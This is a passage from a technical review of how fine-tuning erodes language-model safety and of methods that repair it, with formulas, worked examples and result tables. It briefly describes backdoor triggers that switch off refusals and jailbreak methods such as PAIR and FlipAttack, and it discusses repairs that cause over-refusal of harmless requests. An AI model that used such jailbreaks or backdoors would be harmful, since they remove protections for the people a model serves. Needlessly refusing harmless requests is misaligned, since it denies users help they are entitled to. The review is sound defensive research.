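If g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But Hg can still point along a sensitive direction, and this term acts like an acceleration that steadily bends the path.

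To measure damage, the researchers use the fall in the average log-probability of the desired replies, such as refusals. For a small weight change Δθ, the damage is close to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. F is the Fisher information matrix, an average built from the gradients of the log-probabilities, and its leading eigenvectors span the sensitive subspace. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- A few directions account for nearly all of F, and each has a curvature of at least λ.
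- The initial gradient g has almost no component in these directions.
- Hg has a component in them, with a strength of at least γ.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how these parts combine. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy and the damage to safety is 4y². At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x and does no damage. But the slope along y is −0.2x, so y begins to rise as x grows. After time t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t², so the damage is about 0.04 at t = 1 and 0.64 at t = 2.

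In general, if the displacement along a sensitive direction is γt²/2 and the curvature there is λ, then

damage = ½ λ (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Under the quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 2⁴ = 16. Springer and colleagues offer this law as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden.

### What the proofs establish

One theorem shows that moving a small distance within the sensitive subspace causes damage that grows with the square of that distance, up to an error term. Another shows that, under the instability condition, gradient flow does move into the subspace. For small t, the distance weighted by curvature is at least

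γt²/2 − (a term proportional to εt) − (a term of order t³)

where ε is the small initial overlap. In this formula γ already includes the square root of the curvature, so λ does not appear separately.

The proof of the quartic law combines the two theorems but leaves an error term of order t³, which can be much larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴. The lower bound on the damage may therefore be negative, in which case the proof doesn't guarantee any damage. The law holds in the two-weight example because the damage there is exactly 4y², with no cubic error. For a language model, the law is a plausible approximation but hasn't been proven.

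The law has not been tested directly either, since Springer and colleagues never measured γ or tracked damage over time. It also cannot be extended to whole training runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on maths without a defence, attack success was 7.6% after five epochs and 14.5% after twenty. Fourth-power growth would have multiplied the damage by 256. This comparison does not refute the law, because attack success is a different measure of damage and twenty epochs are well past the early period that the theory covers.

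Their experiments with Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B support other parts of the account. The estimated F had a few dominant eigenvalues, although an estimate from 100 replies cannot have a rank above 100. An overlap score, which combines F with the completed weight change, was usually higher for datasets that damaged safety, but it did not separate the datasets under LoRA. Fine-tuning also did not always damage safety. After LoRA training on 100 maths problems, Llama's harm score on a five-point scale was 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

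### Once, at every step, or with updated directions

The theorems cover training in which nothing restricts the gradient after the start, so developers who checked only that the first update was perpendicular to the sensitive directions would be exposed to the problem. In the two-weight example, a projection applied at every step would keep both y and the damage at zero.

Such a projection can still fail if the sensitive direction rotates as the weights change. Suppose the damage is 4(y − 0.1x²)² instead of 4y². The sensitive direction at the start is the same, but the safe weights now lie on the curve y = 0.1x². Holding y at zero moves the weights off this curve, while unrestricted training happens to follow it. The table gives the approximate damage at t = 2.

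| Restriction | Damage is 4y² | Damage is 4(y − 0.1x²)² |
|---|---|---|
| None after the start | 0.64 | near 0 |
| Fixed projection at every step | 0 | 0.64 |
| Projection updated at every step | 0 | near 0 |

The curve is chosen to illustrate the point, and real models need not behave this way. But it shows that a fixed projection can cause damage as well as prevent it. Springer and colleagues extend their theorem to a sensitive subspace that rotates. In that case, drift is guaranteed only if the acceleration outweighs the rotation. They also accept that a projection that tracks the subspace could avoid the drift.

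Their theorems do not support their description of GuardSpace as a projection that offers only temporary protection. If W_new X = WX holds exactly in every altered layer, the model's outputs on the sampled harmful prompts stay the same however far the weights move, so curvature cannot cause damage on those prompts. In a test of up to eight epochs, attack success stayed near its lowest level with the projection and rose above 20% without it. GuardSpace's remaining weaknesses are those of any null-space method, such as the lack of guaranteed protection on prompts unlike the sample.

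### Does re-estimating the safety gradient answer the objection?

SPF comes closest to the updated projection in the table, since it computes a new safety gradient at every step. If training bends towards a sensitive direction, the inner product should become negative and trigger a correction. What remains is the drift within each step. Zhang and colleagues show that a step perpendicular to the safety gradient raises the safety loss by at most

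½ × c × η² × (squared length of the projected gradient)

where η is the learning rate and c limits the curvature of the safety loss. Halving η divides the limit for each step by four. Training then needs about twice as many steps, so the limit on the total drift falls by roughly half.

This addresses the main mechanism in the objection but leaves gaps. The bound holds only if the k directions contain the whole safety gradient. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam that can break the constraint as Adam can in NSPO. Finally, the bound concerns the loss on one refusal, a narrow sample of safe behaviour.

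The gradient and the curvature also contain different information. At the minimum of the damage curve y = 0.1x², the gradient is zero, so it can't be used to identify which direction is dangerous. If a model already gives the sample refusal with near certainty, its safety gradient is also close to zero, and SPF may react only after some damage has occurred.

The experimental evidence so far favours SPF. As Zhang and colleagues trained for more epochs, attack success under SPF fell towards zero. Under DeepAlign, it rose from 4.6% after five epochs to 26.4% after twenty when Llama was trained on harmful data. But no experiment has measured both SPF's projections and the curvature of the same model, so why SPF works is uncertain.

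An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows why checking for conflict only at the start is inadequate. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety and trained three versions of Llama on them. With one selection method, the models answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With another, they answered 62% to 71%, and one version answered more than it did after random examples. The researchers conclude that damage can occur without conflict, though conflict affects how severe it is. However, they chose the examples before training, so conflicts could still have developed later. SPF would detect those conflicts, so the result is not evidence against it.

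### Refusal signals that lose their influence

Guo and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm mostly in place but disrupts what they call safety routing, the link between that recognition and the output. They first compared the curvature of the refusal loss before and after training on 100 Alpaca examples. The curvature fell in most middle layers, but in the last layer it rose 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the MLP's result to the residual stream. In a similar comparison for science questions, the rise was only 1.2-fold.

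A logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer, showing which words the model would favour if it stopped there. Under this lens, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers after fine-tuning, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and reached a higher level. Fine-tuning had not erased the refusal signal, but a stronger compliance signal had overtaken it.

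The researchers then replaced single activations in the damaged model with those from the safe version. Replacing the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the final layer controls the change, because only the final output step comes after this activation, so replacing it would restore almost any behaviour, wherever the damage was. Replacements in earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that later computation also contributes.

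Refusal was easy to recover, which fits the idea that much of the mechanism survives. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero. In one of the safety-trained Llama versions, beginning each reply with a stock apology lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. But an apology may also make a model decline harmless requests, so this drop alone does not prove that the model still recognises harm.

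Li and colleagues observed a drop in classifier accuracy that seems to contradict this account, but they tested classifiers trained on the original model. These can fail if fine-tuning shifts or rotates the features, even when the information is still there. Training new classifiers on the fine-tuned model would help show whether the information was destroyed. The studies also used different models, and Li and colleagues studied LoRA, while Guo and colleagues traced the signal after full fine-tuning.

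If the routing account is right, preserving the representation of harm is not enough to keep a model safe. SaLoRA preserves the main output directions on harmful prompts, but a compliance signal can still grow in the directions it does not constrain, as in the example where the output changed from (5, 1) to (5, 5). GuardSpace is less vulnerable to this because it limits the layer's whole response to the sampled prompts, including any compliance signal. SPF computes its safety gradient from the probability of an actual refusal, so the gradient reflects every step between recognising a request and answering it. Guo and colleagues tested none of the three methods, and their evidence comes from models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

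## Can a small patch restore lost safety?

Null-space constraints and gradient projections have to be applied during training, so they can't repair a model that is already damaged. Repair methods start from the finished weights. Some remove or shrink part of the LoRA adapter that caused the damage. Others leave the damaged weights alone and add a new update, called a safety patch. The developers of both kinds report large and sometimes complete repairs, but several of the methods did much worse when other teams ran them.

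### Projecting an adapter

The best-known correction dates from 2024. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assumed that the difference between a chat model and its base version contains the directions that matter for safety. For each layer they computed an alignment matrix

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

and a projection onto its output directions

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If the trained adapter changes the layer by ΔW, ĈΔW is the part of the change that lies in those directions. Safe LoRA computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and ĈΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector. If a layer's similarity is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces its ΔW with ĈΔW. The other layers keep their updates, because projecting all of them would remove too much of what the adapter learned.

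Suppose V has the single output direction (1, 0) and τ is 0.7. In one layer, the adapter adds (4, 3) to the output. The projection is (4, 0) and the similarity is 16 ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.8. This is above τ, so the update stays (4, 3). In another layer, the adapter adds (3, 4). The projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9 ÷ (5 × 3) = 0.6. This is below τ, so the projection replaces the update.

Safe LoRA needs no safety data or further training, only two sets of weights that developers of open models usually publish. Llama 2 7B required projection in about 11% of its layers and Llama 3 8B in up to 35%.

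If V is square and has full rank, the formula for Ĉ, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, gives the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. The difference between two sets of trained weights will usually have full rank, for the same reason that measured activations do. The exact version still gave a low harm score in the published test, so the matrix Hsu and colleagues computed was probably not the identity, perhaps because of rounding errors in the inverse.

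A faster version of the projection uses C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm of V (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It took less than 0.01 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact projection. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model's harm score on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.06 with the faster version and 1.18 with the exact one. C isn't a true projection, because it multiplies the part of the update along each output direction uᵢ by σᵢ² ÷ ‖V‖, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value of V. It therefore keeps more of the update along the directions that alignment changed most. If the singular values are small, C also shrinks the whole update, which makes a harmful adapter less harmful regardless of the update's direction.

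### Shrinking what lies outside the subspace

In the example, two similar updates received opposite treatment because they fell on different sides of the threshold. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced the threshold with gradual shrinking. They use both the output and the input directions of V, and keep only as many as account for 95% of its squared size. With P for the projection onto the output directions and R for the one onto the input directions, the trained update ΔW splits into four blocks:

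- D₀ = PΔWR lies in both subspaces.
- D₁ = PΔW(I − R) lies only in the output subspace.
- D₂ = (I − P)ΔWR lies only in the input subspace.
- D₃ = (I − P)ΔW(I − R) lies in neither.

The "closest safe update" is the matrix X, with blocks X₀ to X₃, that minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½(λ₁‖X₁‖² + λ₂‖X₂‖² + λ₃‖X₃‖²)

The first term keeps X close to the trained adapter, and the rest penalise whatever lies outside either subspace. The blocks are perpendicular to one another, so their squared sizes add up and each block has its own solution. For a penalised block, setting the derivative to zero gives (Xᵦ − Dᵦ) + λᵦXᵦ = 0, and therefore

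Xᵦ = Dᵦ ÷ (1 + λᵦ)

D₀ has no penalty and stays unchanged. Each λᵦ is the squared size of its block divided by a reference value, which is the squared size of D₀ plus 5% of the total. A final SVD step returns X to the adapter's original rank.

Suppose the four blocks are the single numbers 3, 1, 2 and 4. Their squares are 9, 1, 4 and 16, so the reference value is 9 + 0.05 × 30 = 10.5. The penalties on the last three blocks are 0.10, 0.38 and 1.52, and the corrected blocks are 3, 0.91, 1.45 and 1.58. The fourth block, which is large and lies outside both subspaces, shrinks most. No penalty can exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so every block keeps at least 1/21 of its value before the SVD step. The objective doesn't measure behaviour, so "safe" here only means similar to what alignment changed.

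Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones. They measured safety by phrase matching on AdvBench and utility on IFEval.

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 73.6% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
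| Gemma 3 4B | Attack success | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | IFEval | 76.5% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA brought attack success back to the original level in both models. The adapter lost about 40% of its IFEval gain in Llama and none in Gemma. Safe LoRA did nearly as well in Gemma but had no effect in Llama. The comparison used Safe LoRA's default threshold of 0.5, and the team mentions only one other value, a lower one that projects fewer layers. A higher threshold might have helped by projecting more layers.

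The experiment also doesn't show why CSULoRA works. If most of an adapter's update lies outside the alignment subspaces, the method shrinks most of the update, and that alone could explain the result. The team didn't include a control that shrank every block equally, which would have shown whether the subspaces matter. This matters because Ponkshe and colleagues had found that the leading directions of this same weight difference contribute to useful learning as well as safety.

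### Translating an unsafe adapter

A fixed subspace limits the correction of every adapter to the same directions. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to compute a different correction for each adapter. Their method, Neural Weight Translation (NeWTral), learns from pairs of rank-32 adapters. One adapter in each pair was trained only on specialist data, such as medical questions, and the other on the same data plus safety examples. The team trained ten adapters of each kind in each of eight fields and kept two pairs per field for testing.

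The translator takes the numbers in one LoRA matrix as its input and outputs a corrected matrix. Two versions of it behave very differently. A cautious one, S, moves the adapter about a quarter of the distance to its safe counterpart and preserves nearly all of its knowledge. An aggressive one, M, moves it further than the whole distance and makes adapters from different fields almost identical, so much of their expertise disappears. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each matrix and mixes the two outputs:

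corrected matrix = (1 − g)S + gM

The router's training loss is the squared distance of this mixture from S plus its squared distance from the safe adapter W_s. Writing d for M − S and setting the derivative to zero gives

g = ⟨W_s − S, d⟩ ÷ (2‖d‖²)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the aggressive output were exactly right, g would be 0.5, so the router leans towards caution by design. Its average values were between 0.18 and 0.30.

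Across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13%, while the adapters trained with safety data averaged 1.4%. Accuracy on specialist questions fell by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for those adapters. Removing a whole field from the translator's training data raised attack success in that field by at most about seven points.

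"Restoring" safety describes this result loosely, because Arazzi and colleagues attached the adapters to base models, which had never learned to refuse. The translator therefore added refusals that nobody had trained into the model or the adapter. A practitioner can apply the translator without any safety data, but its publisher must first train many pairs of adapters, and each base model needs its own translator.

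The method was less effective on adapters from outside the team's own collection. Across 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, the share of misuse prompts that received a coherent harmful answer fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got slightly worse.

The same study reran the two projection methods on its specialist adapters. Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 71% to 54%, and CSULoRA lowered it from 54% to 44%, starting from a chat model. CSULoRA's earlier success was on adapters trained on deliberately unsafe examples. It may be less suited to adapters that weaken refusal as a side effect of ordinary training, though the developers of a rival method ran this test.

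### Repair from one example

Fine-tuning on fresh safety data is the obvious way to add a new update. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), who also developed SPF, report in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example is enough. They fine-tuned damaged models for ten epochs on an exchange in which a general request for help getting around security checks receives a two-sentence refusal. They used an automated search to choose this exchange from 256 candidates, looking for the repair that brought the model closest to its original behaviour on harmful prompts and to its fine-tuned behaviour on ordinary tasks.

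The table shows attack success on the HEx-PHI requests after fine-tuning and after the repair.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| Maths and 100 harmful examples | 93.6% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 17.3% | 96.4% → 10.0% |
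| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

In the models trained on the maths mixture, the repair changed maths accuracy by at most 0.1 points. For a Llama 2 7B model trained to write database queries, the repair took about a minute of GPU time. It also worked when the harmful training data had included the same security question with a harmful answer. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, attack success fell from 96.4% to zero after a repair with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Using more examples in the open models hardly improved safety and began to reduce performance on the task.

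How much safety is restored depends on the example used. In a Llama 2 7B model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, each of three general refusals reduced the rate to 0.3% or less. Refusals about one kind of harm reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%, and a refusal to write malware was the least effective.

### Why one example might be enough

SPF's test for conflict between gradients also applies to a pair of refusals. If their gradients are G₁ and G₂, a small training step on the first also helps with the second when the inner product ⟨G₁, G₂⟩ is positive. If the gradients of all refusals lie mostly along the same few directions, with the same signs, training on one example can replace training on the whole set.

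Zhang and colleagues support this with the two measurements they also reported for SPF. In Llama 2 7B, ten singular directions contained 75% of the safety gradient's squared size, a smaller share than in the three newer models. Twenty directions contained 86% to 95% across all four models. The output directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those from the whole safety set.

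Neither measurement fully supports the argument. Short refusals produce low-rank gradients in any case, and the study doesn't compare them with gradients from equally short harmless exchanges. The overlap leaves out input directions, so it can be 1 even when ⟨G₁, G₂⟩ is zero. It also leaves out signs, so it is 1 when G₂ = −G₁, even though training on the first refusal would then make the second less likely. Publishing the inner products would show whether training on one refusal makes the other more likely.

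The researchers got more direct evidence by adding only the k leading singular directions of the gradient, scaled by a coefficient, to a damaged model. They report in the main text that 20 directions restored the original level of safety, but in an appendix that the refusal rate nearly matched the original level with 50. Both numbers are small compared with the 4,096 dimensions of these matrices.

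They also prove that the number of training steps required grows in proportion to

r × (ℓ ÷ μ) × log(starting loss ÷ final loss)

Here both losses are measured from the lowest achievable loss, r is a measure of the rank of the loss's curvature, ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature's size, and μ relates the gradient to the remaining loss. The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the model. The theorem assumes the curvature has a low rank, whereas the measurements concern the gradient. It also covers only how quickly a model learns the one refusal, not whether the model will then refuse other requests.

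Other explanations also fit the results. Fine-tuning may leave most of the refusal mechanism in place, so that a little training towards refusal restores it, as Guo and colleagues argued when ten safety examples repaired their models. Or the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming. In a published example, the repaired Llama ends its refusal with "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost exactly how the training example ends. After repair, all three models in the table also answered fewer harmful requests than before the damage. Mistral's rate fell from 23.6% to about 17%, which looks more like extra caution than a return to the original behaviour.

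### A patch prepared in advance

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would prefer one patch that works for all of them. In Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, the patch is a rank-64 LoRA adapter that the company trains once for each base model and adds to every customer's finished weights. Its training alternates between two steps:

- Update all the model's weights on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary tasks, which simulates a customer damaging the model.
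- Freeze those weights and train only the adapter, on refusals and ordinary tasks, to repair the model in its current state.

The adapter has to keep working on a series of models with increasing simulated damage, and an ablation test showed that this was essential. Without a patch, the damaged model replied safely to 9.6% of harmful requests. A patch trained only on the undamaged model raised this to 16.0%, and one trained only on the final damaged state had no useful effect (9.0%). The full method reached 100%. Leaving ordinary tasks out of either step produced a patch that made the model repeat the same tokens.

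The team tested TRACE and several earlier methods on fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. The table gives the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that received a reply a trained classifier judged safe. The three harmful datasets differ in both source and size.

| Model and fine-tuning data | No repair | Safe LoRA | One example | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 harmful examples | 18% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
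| Llama, 500 harmful examples | 10% | 8% | 67% | 100% |
| Llama, 1,000 harmful examples | 11% | 23% | 13% | 100% |
| Llama, maths and harmful examples | 12% | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen, 100 harmful examples | 3% | 4% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen, 500 harmful examples | 5% | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen, 1,000 harmful examples | 2% | 38% | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen, maths and harmful examples | 1% | 99% | 40% | 100% |

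TRACE changed accuracy on the customers' own tasks by at most 1.7 points and lowered MMLU from 68.3% to 68.0%. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes and adding it took 0.4 seconds. With a language model as a second judge, the refusal rate was slightly lower, at 94% to 100% of requests. Safe LoRA scored high on mixed data but reduced task performance. For example, it lowered the quality score for Llama's dialogue summaries from 47% to 8% after training on a mixture of summaries and harmful examples.

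The rerun of one-shot repair contradicts the original claim that the method works however many harmful examples caused the damage. The repair fully restored safety in one of the eight cases and failed almost entirely in two. It also cut Llama's accuracy at writing database queries from 81% to 19% in one setting, though accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in the other eleven settings. SPF did well in its developers' tests, but in this rerun the models repaired with it gave safe replies to at most 20% of requests.

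Li and colleagues speculate that some methods make too small a correction for heavily trained models. Different training settings, test requests and judges could also explain the gap, and a team promoting its own method has less reason to tune the others. Still, the results are too far apart to treat one-example repair as reliable yet. TRACE itself has not been independently tested.

### Does a low-rank patch mean that safety is low-rank?

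Li and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that safety remains tied to a few critical directions, even after fine-tuning has shifted all the weights. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the safety signal as lying in a compact subspace. But the rank of a repair measures how many dimensions have to change in a particular damaged model, and the model may use far more dimensions when it refuses.

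Suppose a model has three detectors, for fraud, weapons and malware, each reading a different direction of the activation. A later unit adds their outputs with weights (1, 1, 1), and the model refuses if the total exceeds 3. A request about weapons produces outputs of (0, 4, 0), for a total of 4, so the model refuses. Fine-tuning then reduces the weights to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the total drops to 0.4, and the model answers. Adding (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) to the weights restores all three kinds of refusal. This patch has rank 1 because it changes only one unit's weights, even though refusal still depends on three directions, and it would have rank 1 even if there were a thousand. If fine-tuning had destroyed the detectors instead, no change to the later unit could restore the refusals.

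Arditi and colleagues found that base models already express the refusal direction on harmful prompts. The rank-32 adapters that created refusals in base models, where none had existed, therefore need not be a counterexample. They could use detectors from pretraining and only had to connect them to a refusal.

Low rank is also a weaker restriction than it sounds, because it applies to each matrix separately. TRACE changes seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, with a rank of up to 64 per matrix. Its patch is small compared with the full weights, but it can contain up to 7 × 32 × 64 = 14,336 rank-1 pieces.

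Measurements by Arazzi and colleagues also seem to count against a single low-rank core. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they compared the corrections that separate unsafe adapters from their safe counterparts in different fields. The average cosine between corrections was 0.028, while an unsafe adapter and its own safe counterpart had a cosine of 0.207. They conclude that no fixed direction can make every adapter safe. The effect on activations was much more uniform. Correcting an adapter raised activations along one refusal direction, by 36.7 on harmful prompts and 6.1 on harmless ones.

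The low cosine is still compatible with a useful shared part. Suppose each correction is the sum of a common component and a remainder, and the remainders are perpendicular to the common component and to one another. The cosine between two corrections then equals the common component's share of the squared length. A value of 0.028 would allow a common component with 2.8% of the squared length, or about 17% of the length. The remainders could include chance differences between training runs, unrelated to safety. TRACE shows that a fixed update can work across different kinds of damage, at least in chat models that had already learned to refuse. So the corrections may vary widely between adapters even though a small part of each would be enough to restore safety.

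### More training, unfamiliar attacks and over-refusal

A customer may fine-tune a repaired model again, but the CSULoRA, one-shot repair and TRACE papers did not test whether the repair would last. TRACE kept at least 98.7% of replies safe in models that had trained on customer data for up to 30 epochs, but all of that training came before the patch. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that extra safety training did not protect models from later harmless fine-tuning. This suggests that a repaired model would be just as easy to damage. A company that controls the weights could repair the model again after every round of training, but someone who downloads a repaired model and trains it further would have to do this themselves.

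Most of the tests used plain harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also repaired models trained on data that planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches off refusals. The repair cut attack success in Llama from 92.7% to zero when the trigger was present. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested their repaired models with jailbreak prompts. Li and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

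Arazzi and colleagues tested NeWTral against two jailbreak methods that weren't used in its training. PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, succeeded on 27.9% of requests, down from 71.8% before the correction. FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words, succeeded on 32.7%, down from 88.9%. Both rates are more than twice the 12.2% of requests that the corrected models answered when asked plainly. Arazzi and colleagues say their method doesn't protect against a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it.

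Over-refusal is the most serious gap in the evidence. The studies of CSULoRA, one-shot repair and TRACE include no benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their utility tests cover maths, database queries, summaries, general knowledge and following instructions, which reveal little about needless refusals. Two results suggest that safety repairs can cause over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues scaled up the low-rank version of their repair by more than about 20%, the model began to reject harmless requests. In NeWTral, the aggressive translator used alone lowered accuracy on specialist questions by 23 points on average, which Arazzi and colleagues attribute to needless refusals. The router avoided most of that loss. Li and colleagues say that TRACE recovers the right behaviour on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, but that they have not tried to restore the original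 model's judgement on ambiguous ones.
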